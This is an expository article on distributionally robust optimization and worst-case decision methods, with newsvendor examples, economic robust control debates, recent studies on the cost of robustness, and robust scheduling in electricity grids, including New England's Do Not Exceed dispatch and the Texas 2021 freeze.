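Researchers once expected Wasserstein problems to be hard, and earlier methods could not guarantee finding the best solution. With the formula above, the problem becomes a linear program if the loss is the largest of several linear functions and the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in each variable. A larger radius does not make this program harder to solve.

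If the radius is large enough, the ball contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence, and the worst-case average is then an upper bound on the decision's out-of-sample loss. The proof assumes the true tail falls off exponentially, so it does not cover heavy-tailed losses, for which a designer may most want protection. The ball also allows an outcome at distance ρ from the data with probability up to ε/ρ, so if losses grow without limit as the square of the distance, the worst-case average is infinite for any positive radius.

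### Risk aversion and regularization in another form

CVaR is a worst-case average over reweighted outcomes, and duality leads from this fact to Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for computing it. For N equally likely losses L₁, …, L_N and a worst fraction α, an imaginary opponent may give each loss a probability of up to 1/(αN). The dual of the opponent's problem is to minimize, over a threshold τ,

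τ + (1/αN) Σ max(Lᵢ − τ, 0)

For the seller's three records and α = 2/3, no record can have a probability above one half. The worst-case average profit is therefore 500, the same as for the Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.059.

According to Kuhn and colleagues, this property also holds for every risk measure that satisfies a technical continuity condition and a standard list of axioms known as coherence. Someone who trusts the probabilities but dislikes large losses can therefore make exactly the same choices as someone who cares only about averages but distrusts the probabilities, so their decisions alone do not reveal which is which.

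Wasserstein balls are similarly related to regularization, which penalizes extreme solutions to prevent overfitting. For a convex loss with no limits on the data, the worst-case average equals the ordinary average plus ε times the steepness of the loss, the most it can change per unit change in the data. In the newsvendor problem, the steepness is the same for every order, so the penalty doesn't affect the choice. In other problems, the steepness depends on the decision.

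Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated an investor who chooses among ten assets and minimizes the average loss plus ten times the CVaR over the worst 20% of cases. The steepness is 1 + 10/0.2 = 51 times the largest share of the portfolio in any one asset. A larger radius therefore leads the investor to diversify more, until each asset has a 10% share. Choosing a radius between zero and the level that produces equal shares requires data.

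Many penalties that machine learning engineers already used can be interpreted as forms of distributional robustness. This helps explain why they work on new data, since a model with a small penalty depends less on the exact values in its training set. The survey by Kuhn and colleagues also connects distributional robustness to adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on examples altered to mislead it.

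### Hansen and Sargent's version for economics

According to *Policymaking under uncertainty*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, some economists turned to robust control because central banks have to prepare for rare events that have few precedents and whose probabilities are hard to assign. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed the best-known economic version. Their version works like the misspecification criterion of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues, but with a single listed model. An imaginary opponent changes the model's probabilities to lower the average payoff, and incurs a penalty of θ times the relative entropy of the change.

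The opponent's best response multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to exp(−payoff/θ). For the seller's three records and θ = 289, the day with a profit of 400 becomes twice as likely as each of the others. The resulting distribution is also the worst one in the Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.059, because the penalty and the radius are two ways of limiting the same opponent.

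The penalty also connects the method to H-infinity control. If the model's shocks are normal with variance 1, shifting their mean by w produces a relative entropy of w²/2. The opponent's penalty is therefore proportional to the square of the disturbance, as in the H-infinity game, and θ corresponds to γ².

### Sims's objection

Christopher Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), argued that such methods are useful shortcuts but do not improve on ordinary probabilities. He wrote that a worst-case choice implies a belief about the world, and that the decision-maker should discard the result if that belief obviously makes no sense. The worst distribution can also change from one decision to the next, so someone who always chooses this way may accept a series of bets that together are certain to lose money.

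This could happen under Scarf's rule if a seller stocked two papers with the same readership, one at a service level of 60% and the other at 99%. In the worst case, demand is 137 on 40% of days for the first paper and 398 on 1% of days for the second. The seller cannot believe both worst cases. But the heavy-tailed distribution that Das and colleagues identified justifies both orders, so the two choices are consistent. However, its infinite variance contradicts the seller's assumption of a standard deviation of 30, and the seller still has to ask whether such a heavy tail is credible for newspapers.

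Hansen and Sargent's main reply to the charge of absurd beliefs is to limit the opponent to models that the available data could not easily rule out. They measure how hard a model is to rule out by the chance that a statistical test would pick the wrong model. For example, if the seller's demand has a standard deviation of 30, a test based on 20 days of sales would choose wrongly between means of 90 and 100 about 23% of the time. After 100 days the error rate would be 5%, and the seller could reasonably exclude a mean of 90. Limiting the opponent this way keeps the worst case plausible, but it doesn't prove that a rational person should plan for it.

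Defenders also cite evidence that people dislike unknown odds. Kuhn and colleagues list findings from psychology and neuroscience, including experiments in which rhesus macaques chose between gambles for juice. Sims would not accept this as a reason to advise a central bank to avoid unknown odds, because the way people behave may not be the way a central bank should.

He also objected that economists applied worst-case methods to minor uncertainties and ignored larger ones. The monetary policy studies he reviewed allowed for errors around one approximate model but left out the possibility that interest rates reach zero and the central bank loses control of prices. They also made firm assumptions about whether inflation has lasting effects on output.

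Sims showed with a simple formula how the form of a model can hide uncertainty. Suppose a policymaker wants ax to be close to a target y, where x is the policy setting and its effect a has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Minimizing the average squared miss gives x = 0.8y, or 8.08 for a target of 10.1. But if the model describes only deviations from a normal state in which x and y are both 10, the uncertainty applies only to the last 0.1, and the policymaker sets x to 10.08, almost the 10.1 that would be best if a were known to be 1.

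Hansen and Sargent's opponent can alter probabilities in more ways than changing a few coefficients, which answers part of this second objection. But the opponent cannot add a limit on interest rates to a model that has none. Sims concluded that worst-case calculations deserve an important place in policy analysis, provided economists use them to assess uncertainty, not to replace that assessment.

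## Measuring what distributional robustness costs and protects, 2017–2026

Sims judged worst-case methods by whether the beliefs behind them make sense. A more practical test is out-of-sample performance, or how well a decision performs on data not used to choose it. Researchers have used this test to measure how much average performance a robust decision gives up and what protection it gains. Their results can seem to conflict, partly because they define the loss and the protection differently.

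### Why a little robustness is cheap

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, studied a penalty version of the problem, like Hansen and Sargent's. The opponent lowers the average reward f and incurs a penalty equal to the φ-divergence divided by δ, so a larger δ means more robustness. When δ is small, the opponent's best response is simple:

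1. Suppose the opponent multiplies each outcome's probability by 1 + h, where h averages zero. For small changes, a smooth divergence is about ½φ″(1) times the average of h².
2. The opponent therefore minimizes E[f] + E[hf] + φ″(1)E[h²]/(2δ). The minimum is at h = −δ(f − E[f])/φ″(1), so each bad outcome becomes more likely in proportion to how far it falls below the average.
3. Substituting this h gives E[f] − δ Var[f]/(2φ″(1)), plus terms much smaller than δ.

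A slightly robust decision therefore maximizes the mean minus a small multiple of the variance. For a ball of radius r, the same reasoning gives a worst-case mean of about E[f] minus √(2r/φ″(1)) standard deviations. For the newspaper seller's three sales records and a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.059, the formula gives a worst-case average profit of 501, while the exact figure is 500.

The mean and the variance respond differently because the nominal decision already maximizes the mean. At a maximum the slope is zero, so moving the decision by an amount proportional to δ lowers the mean only in proportion to δ². The variance usually has a nonzero slope there, so it falls in proportion to δ. Gotoh and colleagues proved that the effects on new data have the same orders, δ² for the mean and δ for the variance.

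The table shows the effect for the seller with normally distributed demand, who reduces the order below the nominal optimum of 107.6.

| Order | Average profit | Standard deviation of profit | Average over the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107.6 | 484.1 | 200 | −49 |
| 105 | 483.7 | 192 | −39 |
| 100 | 480.3 | 175 | −19 |
| 95 | 473.7 | 158 | 1 |
| 90 | 463.7 | 141 | 21 |

The first reduction, of 2.6 papers, costs less than 0.5 a day and lowers the standard deviation by about 8. The last, of five papers, costs 10 a day and lowers it by 17, so lowering the standard deviation by one unit costs about ten times as much as in the first reduction.

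### Choosing the radius from data

Designers often choose the radius so that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. Gotoh and colleagues tried this in examples from portfolio choice, inventory management and logistic regression, and found the resulting decisions too conservative. Gotoh, Kim and Lim explain in a later paper, *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), that designers set these confidence levels without looking at the data or the objective, so there is no reason to expect a 95% set to perform well.

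Their alternative uses the bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new data by drawing from the existing records with replacement:

1. Draw many artificial datasets from the records.
2. For each dataset, find the best decision at several values of δ.
3. Estimate the mean and variance of the reward when these decisions meet data other than those behind them, and average the results for each δ.
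4. Plot the mean against the variance and choose a point on the curve.

The designer might stop adding robustness where further reducing the variance starts to lower the mean noticeably. Cross-validation, the usual way to choose such a parameter in machine learning, is normally used to maximize only the average, so it would tend to give too little robustness here, where the main benefit is lower variance. The bootstrap relies on the recorded data, so it cannot show how a decision would perform if the future differed from the past.

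### When plain optimization is already best

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proved that in a broad class of problems with plenty of data, robustness cannot improve on the average performance of empirical optimization, which treats the recorded data as the true distribution. Lam measures performance by the optimality gap, the amount by which a decision's true objective value falls short of the best possible.

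With n records, the error in the decision is approximately a random part of size 1/√n plus a shift λK, where λ is the degree of robustness and K is the direction in which robustness moves the decision. Near the optimum, the gap grows as the square of the error, so the average gap has one term from the randomness and another from the shift. Robustness adds the shift term without reducing the random one. Lam's theorem also shows that, in the limit of large samples, empirical optimization does at least as well as robust optimization for anyone who especially dislikes large gaps. The same argument applies to regularization and to several Bayesian methods.

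The theorem allows gains that vanish as data accumulate. Suppose someone estimates a quantity whose true value is 10 from records with a standard deviation of 10. The plain average has a mean squared error of 100/n. Shrinking it towards zero by the best possible fraction reduces the error to 100/(n + 1), an improvement of 9% with ten records but only 0.1% with 1,000. The best fraction also depends on the true value, which is unknown in practice.

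Lam also assumes a smooth problem, a fixed number of decision variables and a radius that shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Most importantly, Lam assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the recorded data, so the theorem is not an argument against robustness when the distribution may change. It also does not contradict Gotoh and colleagues, because the gap does not include the variance of the reward. If the decision-maker's objective is a tail measure such as CVaR, the theorem implies that minimizing CVaR on the recorded data is hard to improve on.

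### The cost in linear quadratic control

Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, asked how much worse a robust controller performs than an "oracle", the best linear controller for the true distribution of disturbances. The robust controller's designer knows the system's equations but not that distribution. The designer has N recorded disturbance sequences and allows for every zero-mean distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around them. The Wasserstein distance here is the root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

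Their bound on the loss applies when the ball contains the true distribution:

1. A linear controller's average quadratic cost depends on the disturbances only through their covariance matrix.
2. Every covariance matrix in the ball differs from the sample's by at most ρ(2β + ρ), where β is the sample's largest standard deviation in any direction. It therefore differs from the true one by at most twice that.
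3. The robust controller's true cost cannot exceed its worst-case cost, which cannot exceed the oracle's worst-case cost.
4. The robust controller therefore costs at most 1 + 2ρ(2β + ρ)/s² times as much as the oracle, where s is the smallest true standard deviation in any direction.

The excess cost thus grows at most linearly when the radius is small and at most quadratically at larger radii. With β = s = 1, the bound on the excess is 4% for a radius of 0.01, 42% for 0.1 and 600% for 1. Because these are upper limits, they are compatible with the second-order loss that Gotoh and colleagues found.

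Martin and Belgioioso tested the bound on a simulated system with two states, one noisy measurement and normally distributed disturbances. With 50 or 100 samples, a small radius lowered the true cost because it offset some of the error in the estimated distribution. With many more samples, any increase in the radius raised the cost. Lam's result would suggest this pattern, although the controller problem does not exactly match Lam's setting.

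The guarantee requires far more data than the benefit does. The number of samples needed to keep the excess to at most ε grows as 1/ε^d, where d is the dimension of the disturbance sequence. In the experiment d was 14, so halving the permitted excess would multiply the required sample by 2¹⁴, or 16,384. Martin and Belgioioso call this number "prohibitively large". Their bound held in the simulations with far fewer samples, often when the true distribution lay outside the ball. Robust controllers can therefore perform well in cases that the theorem does not cover, but in those cases designers have only the simulations to rely on.

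### Light-tailed disturbances and heavy-tailed losses

The theorem also requires very light tails. The average of exp(‖ξ‖^γ), where ξ is the disturbance sequence, must be finite for some γ above 2. Bounded disturbances satisfy this condition, but even normally distributed ones do not, so the experiment did not meet this requirement either.

The condition matters because a finite sample can miss a rare event that dominates the true distribution. Suppose a disturbance of size 1,000 occurs once in 1,000 periods, while ordinary disturbances have a size of about 1. A record of 100 periods has a 90% chance of missing the large disturbance. The true distribution would then lie at a distance of about √(0.001 × 1,000²), or 32, from the record because of that event alone, and a designer who saw only the record would have no reason to choose so large a radius. With light tails, an event that rare would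 be only slightly larger than those already on record.

Light-tailed disturbances can still cause heavy-tailed losses if the system amplifies the larger ones. In the forest-fire model, normally distributed sparks led to fires whose sizes followed a power law. As a simpler example, if each extra unit of overload on a network is half as likely as the one before but doubles the damage, overloads have a light, exponential tail. The chance of a loss of size s or more, however, falls only as 1/s, so the average loss is infinite.

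Feedback can have the same effect when its gain varies randomly. A loop might halve its error on 80% of steps, double it on the other 20%, and receive a small bounded disturbance at every step. The error usually stays small, but occasionally several doublings come close together and make it large. By a theorem Harry Kesten proved in 1973, the chance of an error larger than s falls only about as fast as 1/s². The average squared error, which linear quadratic control minimizes, is therefore infinite.

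Martin and Belgioioso's model has neither mechanism, because its system is linear with known coefficients and its loss grows only as the square of the disturbance. Real systems can have thresholds, uncertain gains and actuators that reach their limits, so an engineer who has confirmed that the disturbances are light-tailed must still examine the tail of the losses.

### Uncertainty sets without any data in them

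Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, consider predictions, such as those of a neural network, that are usually accurate but have no useful error bound. An uncertainty set large enough to guarantee that it contains the true value may then be too large to be useful.

They illustrated the difficulty using ordinary robust optimization on simulated data. A buyer must meet a requirement at the lowest cost by choosing among 50 items with uncertain prices. The uncertainty set is an ellipsoid of prices around the average of 4,000 training records, and the buyer tests each plan on 1,000 new records. Measured by squared distance, the sets that gave the best compromises between average and worst cost were at most 12% as large as the set containing 99% of the training records. These small sets contained no training or test records. Once the size passed about 17%,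 even the worst cost on the test data began to rise.

For normally distributed prices, Kurtz and van Parys are too harsh in concluding that the formal guarantee is practically useless because it covers only prices inside the set. With 50 items, the 99% ellipsoid has a squared radius of about 76, and 12% of that is about 9. A typical price record lies far outside this smaller set, at a squared distance of about 50. But a squared radius of 9 adds a reserve of three standard deviations of the plan's total cost. A given plan would exceed its promised cost limit only about 0.1% of the time, because errors in the 50 separate prices largely cancel in the total.

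Lam had already made a similar point about ambiguity sets in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019). Certain divergence balls give the best available statistical guarantee for a constraint even though they may have no chance of containing the true distribution. The set only has to be large enough in the directions that affect the decision. But such arguments require some knowledge of how the errors behave, which no one has for the predictions that concern Kurtz and van Parys.

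### Regret measured against a robust benchmark

Regret is the extra cost of a decision compared with a benchmark that knew more. In the classical version, which Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, the benchmark knows the true parameters. Kurtz and van Parys use a weaker benchmark, which knows how large the prediction error may be but not its direction. They define adversarial regret as

A(x, γ) = (worst cost of x when the error is at most γ) − (lowest worst cost any decision could achieve for that γ)

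Their method, GARO, minimizes α subject to A(x, γ) ≤ αφ(γ) for every γ in a chosen range. The function φ, unrelated to the divergence function above, sets how much regret is acceptable as the error grows. With φ = 1, GARO minimizes the largest adversarial regret.

The newspaper seller shows how this differs from older rules. The forecast is 100 papers, and the error could be anything up to 30. A seller who knew that the error was at most γ would order 100 − γ and be sure of earning 6(100 − γ). For an order q between 70 and 100, the adversarial regret is largest either at γ = 0, where it is 6(100 − q), or at γ = 30, where it is 4(q − 70). Ordering 88 papers makes both equal to 72, which is the smallest possible value of the largest regret.

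| Rule | Order | Profit at demand of 70 | Profit at demand of 100 | Profit at demand of 130 | Largest adversarial regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 | 300 | 600 | 600 | 120 |
| Robust, for demand of 70 to 130 | 70 | 420 | 420 | 420 | 180 |
| Classical regret | 106 | 276 | 576 | 636 | 144 |
| GARO with φ = 1 | 88 | 348 | 528 | 528 | 72 |

Under classical regret, the seller orders more than under the nominal rule, because missing high demand counts as regret. The resulting order of 106 earns less than the nominal order both when the forecast is exact and in the worst case. Kurtz and van Parys found the same weakness in a facility-location example. GARO avoids it by leaving out the profit the seller might have made from good luck.

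In the simulated purchasing problem, GARO usually gave a better compromise between average and worst cost than the older methods. Its results were less consistent when prices had a heavy tail with infinite variance. GARO settings that gave a low average cost then gave a higher worst cost than most other methods. Ordinary robust optimization also did badly, with a higher 90th-percentile cost than the nominal plan, probably because its ellipsoid depends on a sample covariance matrix, which a few enormous prices can distort.

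GARO's guarantee holds for every error size in the range, without a probability model. But α may be large, in which case no single decision does well across the whole range. The designer must still choose φ and the largest error to consider.

### What counts as cost and as protection

The four studies do not measure the same trade-off:

| Study | Cost | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Gotoh and colleagues (2017) | Lower average reward on new data | Lower variance of the reward |
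| Lam (2021) | Larger gap from the best true objective value | No separate measure |
| Martin and Belgioioso | Higher true average cost than the oracle | A limit on that same average cost |
| Kurtz and van Parys | Higher average cost on test data | Lower 90th-percentile and worst cost on test data |

When data are plentiful, robustness can seem to have only drawbacks if average performance is the only measure, but a small amount can be well worth having if the spread or upper percentiles of losses also matter. None of these measures is strong evidence about very rare losses. For example, the largest loss in 1,000 test records is little guide to a loss that occurs once in 100,000.

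In their 2026 paper, Gotoh and colleagues call it a "quirk" of the field that researchers optimize robustness without measuring it. They propose measuring it by worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which a decision's worst-case average cost rises as the ambiguity set begins to grow from a single distribution. This rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost if a smooth divergence defines the set, and equals the difference between the highest and lowest possible costs if total variation does.

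The choice of set can therefore change which of two decisions is more robust. Suppose the first has a loss of 100 with probability 1% and otherwise no loss, and the second has a loss of 0 or 40 with equal probability. The first has a standard deviation of about 10 and a range of 100, and the second has a standard deviation of 20 and a range of 40. The first is therefore more robust under a smooth divergence but less robust under total variation. A designer who worries about rare large losses would want the total variation ranking.

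Measuring sensitivity also helps designers find changes to the system that reduce how much average performance they must give up for robustness. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a contract that lets a retailer return unsold stock. Suppose the newspaper seller's supplier refunds 2 for each unsold paper and raises its price per paper from 4 to 4.30. An order of 107.6 still earns an average of 484 a day, but the standard deviation falls from 200 to 160 because the supplier now bears part of the risk.

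## Robust methods in electricity grids, 2011–2026

Electricity grids are a demanding test of robust methods because grid operators must decide every day how much to spend on protection, and a shortage can black out a city. Operators have long followed one worst-case rule. Since about 2011, researchers have offered them more general robust methods, which they have only partly adopted.

### Unit commitment, reserves and the n-1 rule

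Large power plants can take hours to start, so the grid operator decides a day ahead which ones to run in each hour. Engineers call this unit commitment. The operator looks for the cheapest schedule that meets forecast demand, given each plant's fuel cost, start-up cost and minimum output. On the day, the operator solves a second problem, called dispatch, to set how much each running plant produces.

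The demand forecast is a nominal model, and operators don't trust it completely, so they also require a certain number of megawatts (MW) in reserve, from plants that are running below full output or can start quickly. The scheduling software treats this requirement as one more constraint.

The size of the reserve depends largely on the n-1 rule, under which the system must survive the loss of any one component, such as a generator, transformer or line. Let δⱼ be 1 if component j fails and 0 if it works. The rule requires the plan to work for every combination with Σδⱼ ≤ 1. This is worst-case design with a budget of one failure. It ignores probabilities, so a line that fails every month counts the same as one that has never failed.

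Planners can also limit the worst case. Offshore Engineer (2023) describes a New England planning rule from 2016 under which no single failure may remove more than 1,200 MW. Developers must therefore keep each connection within that limit, and the operator needs less reserve.

Extending the rule to n-K, the loss of any K components, rapidly increases the number of cases to check. A network with 3,000 components has 3,000 possible single failures, 4.5 million pairs and 4.5 billion triples. Operators therefore check the single failures and a short list of combinations with a common cause, such as two circuits on the same row of towers.

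### Reserves in the wrong place

A reserve requirement counts spare megawatts, but the network may be unable to deliver them where they are needed. Suppose a grid has a northern and a southern zone, joined by a line that can carry 500 MW. Forecast demand is 400 MW in the north and 600 MW in the south, and either could be 10% higher. Three plants are available:

- Plant A, in the north, can produce 1,200 MW at a cost of 20 per megawatt-hour.
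- Plant B, in the south, can produce 120 MW at 30.
- Plant C, also in the south, can produce between 20 and 80 MW at 50, plus a fixed cost of 1,000 if it is switched on.

With A and B running, the grid has 320 MW to spare at forecast demand, more than three times a 10% reserve requirement. But 300 MW of this is in the north, and the line to the south is full. If southern demand rises to 660 MW, the south is short by 40 MW. The table gives the cost for one hour, ignoring equipment failures and valuing each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at 5,000.

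| Plants switched on | Cost at forecast demand | Cost if southern demand is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 21,000 | 221,600 |
| A, B and C | 22,400 | 24,600 |

A robust schedule switches on C, which costs 1,400 more on an ordinary day but is cheaper on average if the chance of high southern demand exceeds 0.7%. The operator could get the same schedule by requiring 60 MW of reserve in the south, and many operators set local requirements. These operators must decide in advance where the bottlenecks will be, whereas a robust model calculates this for each day.

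### The New England study

The best-known robust model for this problem came from Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT, Andy Sun of Georgia Tech and three researchers at ISO New England, the company that runs the region's grid. Their 2013 paper, *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*, has two stages. The operator chooses the schedule x before knowing demand d, and the dispatch y afterwards:

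min over x of [ start-up cost of x + max over d in D of ( min over y of dispatch cost of y ) ]

The dispatch y must be feasible for x and d. The uncertainty set D gives each location a range of demand and uses an error budget to limit the combined deviation from forecast demand across all locations.

A computer can solve the problem by repeating three steps:

1. Find the cheapest schedule for the demand cases considered so far.
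2. Search D for the demand that would make this schedule most expensive to operate.
3. If the cost is higher than the first step allowed for, add information about this case and start again. Otherwise, stop.

The second step is the hardest. Replacing the dispatch problem with its dual, as in the budget method for a single constraint, produces an objective that multiplies demand by price, so the search for the worst demand is not convex. The method in the 2013 paper finds a demand that is worse than any similar one, but it may miss a worse one elsewhere in the set.

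Bertsimas and colleagues tested the model on data for the New England grid, with about 300 generators and 2,800 network nodes. For comparison, they scheduled the same plants using the forecast and a reserve requirement. They then simulated dispatch under many random demands, with a high penalty for shortages and other violations. The robust schedules cost less on average, varied much less in cost and incurred lower penalties. ISO New England's *ISO-NE's research recognized internationally by INFORMS* (2015) described the result as greater reliability and "a sizable savings".

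A robust method can have a lower average cost than the reserve method, despite the price of robustness, because the reserve method does not minimize average cost either. It chooses a schedule for one forecast and adds a margin. In the two-zone example, rare shortages make its average cost high. A stochastic program given the true distribution of demand would have the lowest average cost.

The saving also depends on how the researchers value a shortage. If unmet demand in the example cost 500 per megawatt-hour instead of 5,000, plant C would be worth switching on only when the chance of high demand exceeded 7.6%. The simulated demands resembled those the uncertainty set allowed, so the study is better evidence about ordinary forecast errors than about extreme events.

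The two-stage model also unrealistically lets the dispatcher see the whole day's demand before setting any plant's output, when a real dispatcher knows only the demand so far. If demand will rise by 100 MW and a plant can add only 50 MW an hour, the plant has to start increasing output two hours ahead, when the dispatcher may not yet know about the rise. *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem* (Lorca, Sun and colleagues, 2015) removed this foresight by using simplified affine rules, which set each plant's output from the demand seen so far. In tests that included a real system with 2,736 nodes, this model did better than both the deterministic and the two-stage robust models on cost and reliability.

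### Do Not Exceed dispatch

In 2015 ISO New England announced that it was applying the robust method in a project called Do Not Exceed dispatch. The project changed how wind farms receive instructions, but not how the company schedules conventional plants.

Wind farms in New England previously produced as much as the wind allowed. When their output threatened to overload a line, operators telephoned them one by one and told them to reduce it. ISO New England (2022) explained in a regulatory filing that operators had to cut output early and by more than necessary because these calls took so long.

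The new system started on 25 May 2016. Each wind farm now receives an upper limit every five minutes and may produce any amount between its minimum output and that limit. According to ISO New England, river hydro plants joined in April 2017 and solar plants in December 2023.

The research behind the project reverses the usual robust problem. Instead of starting with an uncertainty set and looking for a decision that withstands it, the operator looks for the largest set that the grid can withstand. Qiu, Li and Wang (2015), in *Data-Driven Do-Not-Exceed Limits*, describe the original version, by three ISO New England researchers. Wind farm i gets a range from lᵢ to uᵢ, and the operator maximizes

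Σ priceᵢ × (uᵢ − lᵢ)

Conventional plants must be able to adjust to every combination of outputs within these ranges so that the grid stays within its limits. *An evaluation of algorithms to solve for do-not-exceed limits for renewable resources* treats the calculation as a two-stage robust optimization problem.

A wide range is useful only if the wind is likely to fall inside it. Qiu and colleagues tested the original method on a small network with two wind farms, and its ranges contained the actual wind output only 37.5% of the time. When they instead chose ranges to contain as many recorded outcomes as possible, this rose to 87.9%. They had considered a distributionally robust version but said it was overly conservative and led to non-convex problems.

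The limits that ISO New England sends out seem to come from a simpler calculation. Jaren Lutenegger, a manager at the company, described it in testimony attached to the 2022 filing:

1. The dispatch software finds the cheapest output for each wind farm, using its price offer, a forecast of its potential output and the limits of the transmission network.
2. The company then checks whether the network has any spare capacity. If it does, a wind farm may exceed the output from the first step by the amount the network can carry, provided the extra power is worth its price.

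Lutenegger explains these steps without mentioning an uncertainty set or a search for the worst case, but the result can still be robust. Suppose two wind farms share a line that can carry 100 MW, and the first step gives them 40 and 30 MW. The company could divide the spare 30 MW equally and set limits of 55 and 45 MW. Any lower outputs would also fit on the line, because both farms load it in the same direction. The worst case is therefore clearly both farms producing at their limits, and checking it takes one ordinary calculation.

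A search for the worst case is necessary when power from one wind farm relieves a line that another loads, or when a sudden drop in wind could use up the reserves. ISO New England's *ISO-NE incorporates wind-powered resources into real-time dispatch*, which announced the launch, credited a risk-management tool developed with university researchers. The testimony does not rule out that the software includes such a tool, but the available descriptions support only the conclusion that robust optimization inspired the system and that its upper limits provide a robust kind of guarantee.

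Lutenegger testified that the new system eliminated manual curtailment of wind for reliability and used the transmission network more efficiently. Automation probably accounts for much of this improvement. The project also gave wind farms a larger part in setting prices. *Do Not Exceed Dispatch Requirements* (Lowell, 2015) told wind farm owners that the company would first reduce the output of those with higher price offers. No published comparison separates the benefit of robustness from the benefits of faster instructions and better prices.

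### Why operators still use fixed reserves

Accounts of how widely operators use robust methods conflict. *On Decision-Dependent Uncertainties in Power Systems with High-Share Renewables* describes robust optimization as "widely adopted in real power systems". Its two examples are the US operators PJM, which has developed a two-stage method with the equipment maker Alstom Grid since 2012, and California's CAISO. But developing a method is weaker evidence of adoption than running a market with it, and even the New England project is less robust in operation than in its research papers.

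ISO New England itself has continued to invest in reserves, opening a day-ahead market for them in March 2025. It later proposed changing the market's parameters, partly to account better for wind and solar power. Grid planners still set reserve requirements in advance, according to Polaris Systems Optimization (2026), a consultancy that considers this increasingly poor engineering.

Distributionally robust dispatch is further from routine use. Researchers have designed models that jointly set the output of conventional plants and the limits for wind farms, and have solved them efficiently on standard test networks. An operator would also have to defend its choice of ambiguity set to the companies trading in its market.

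Prices are one obstacle. In the two-zone example, plant B sets the southern price at 30 on an ordinary day. Plant C produces its minimum of 20 MW and earns 600, but costs 2,000 to run. Someone has to pay its owner the missing 1,400, and the market price doesn't show why. A reserve requirement, by contrast, can have its own price, so plant owners can see what the operator is buying and compete to supply it.

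Consumers may object to the opposite problem, a cheap schedule that exposes them to high prices when demand exceeds the forecast. *Risk-Aware Security-Constrained Unit Commitment* (Bienstock, Dvorkin and colleagues, 2023) addresses this exposure in the scheduling problem itself by changing what the operator minimizes, so market participants would still have to agree how much to pay for the protection.

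A robust schedule is also harder to explain. If the operator switches on an expensive plant because of the n-1 rule, it can name the generator or line whose failure would cause a shortage. If it uses a two-stage model, it has to justify the same decision with a pattern of demand that an algorithm selected from the uncertainty set and that may never occur. A company that loses money from the decision can dispute the set, the budget and the penalty for shortages.

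Computing time matters because a day-ahead market has to produce results within hours. Ordinary unit commitment already involves thousands of yes-or-no decisions, and the robust version requires solving it repeatedly, with a difficult search in between. Better algorithms have reduced the computing time, as the tests by Lorca and colleagues show, but they do not resolve the objections about prices and transparency.

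At a conference held by the federal regulator, ISO New England (2020) reported that its operators feared becoming too dependent on automated tools, which may not always be available, and losing the skill to calculate voltage and stability limits by hand. Commitment and dispatch software generally receives these limits as fixed numbers from separate programs that use more detailed models, so the reliability of a robust schedule depends on how accurate the limits are.

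Robust methods may be adopted in planning before daily scheduling. ISO New England's *ISO-NE collaboration with Dartmouth assesses power system risks* (2026) presents a method for assessing transmission security in severe heat waves and cold snaps. The method needs much less computation than earlier risk assessments and is more accurate for rare, extreme outcomes. It measures risk but does not select protections, which planners must still choose.

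### Texas, February 2021

A severe freeze in February 2021 disabled power plants across Texas, along with much of the gas supply that fed them. The federal energy regulator FERC and the reliability organization NERC jointly found that an average of about 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days in the area run by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT. At the worst point, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off 20,000 MW of demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and over 200 died in the storm.

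The event was far outside any uncertainty set based on independent failures. If a fleet had 600 plants of 150 MW each, and each plant had an independent 5% chance of being out of service, an average of 4,500 MW would be unavailable, with a standard deviation of about 800 MW. An outage of 34,000 MW would be 37 standard deviations above that average. The n-1 rule would protect against only one more plant failing.

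ERCOT had also prepared a severe scenario for that winter, with about 14,000 MW of outages and a peak demand of about 67,200 MW. Demand would have reached an estimated 76,800 MW if every customer had stayed connected. The scenario's peak demand was 12.5% below that estimate, and it allowed for less than half of the actual outages.

A wider uncertainty set would have been plausible, because a freeze in February 2011 had already forced ERCOT to cut off 4,000 MW of load, and federal investigators had then recommended protecting plants against cold. Bertsimas and Sim's advice to apply the error budget to independent sources of error fits this case well. The source here is temperature, since a single cold spell can disable hundreds of plants and raise demand at the same time.

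Even with an uncertainty set that included the freeze, robust unit commitment could not have given ERCOT a schedule that met demand, because it chooses among existing plants and too few of them could run. The calculation would have revealed the shortage in advance, but preventing the shortage required decisions made years earlier, such as insulating plants, securing their fuel and building stronger links to neighbouring grids.

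### Virginia, July 2024

On 10 July 2024 a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. According to NERC's incident review, automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, causing six faults in 82 seconds, each with a brief dip in voltage. Many data centres have protection systems that switch to backup power after three such dips in a minute. Demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 MW almost at once.

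This was a sudden loss of demand, whereas grid operators usually prepare for a sudden loss of supply. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting equipment that supported it. There were no blackouts, but NERC warned that the same mechanism could cause larger losses as data centres grow.

An ordinary uncertainty set might have contained a loss of this size. In an area with a demand of 20,000 MW, a loss of 1,500 MW is a 7.5% change, within the 10% range of the New England study. However, a model with hourly demand assumes that plants have time to adjust, and this change took seconds. The loss was also concentrated in one type of customer in one small area, and an error budget spread over many locations may exclude it.

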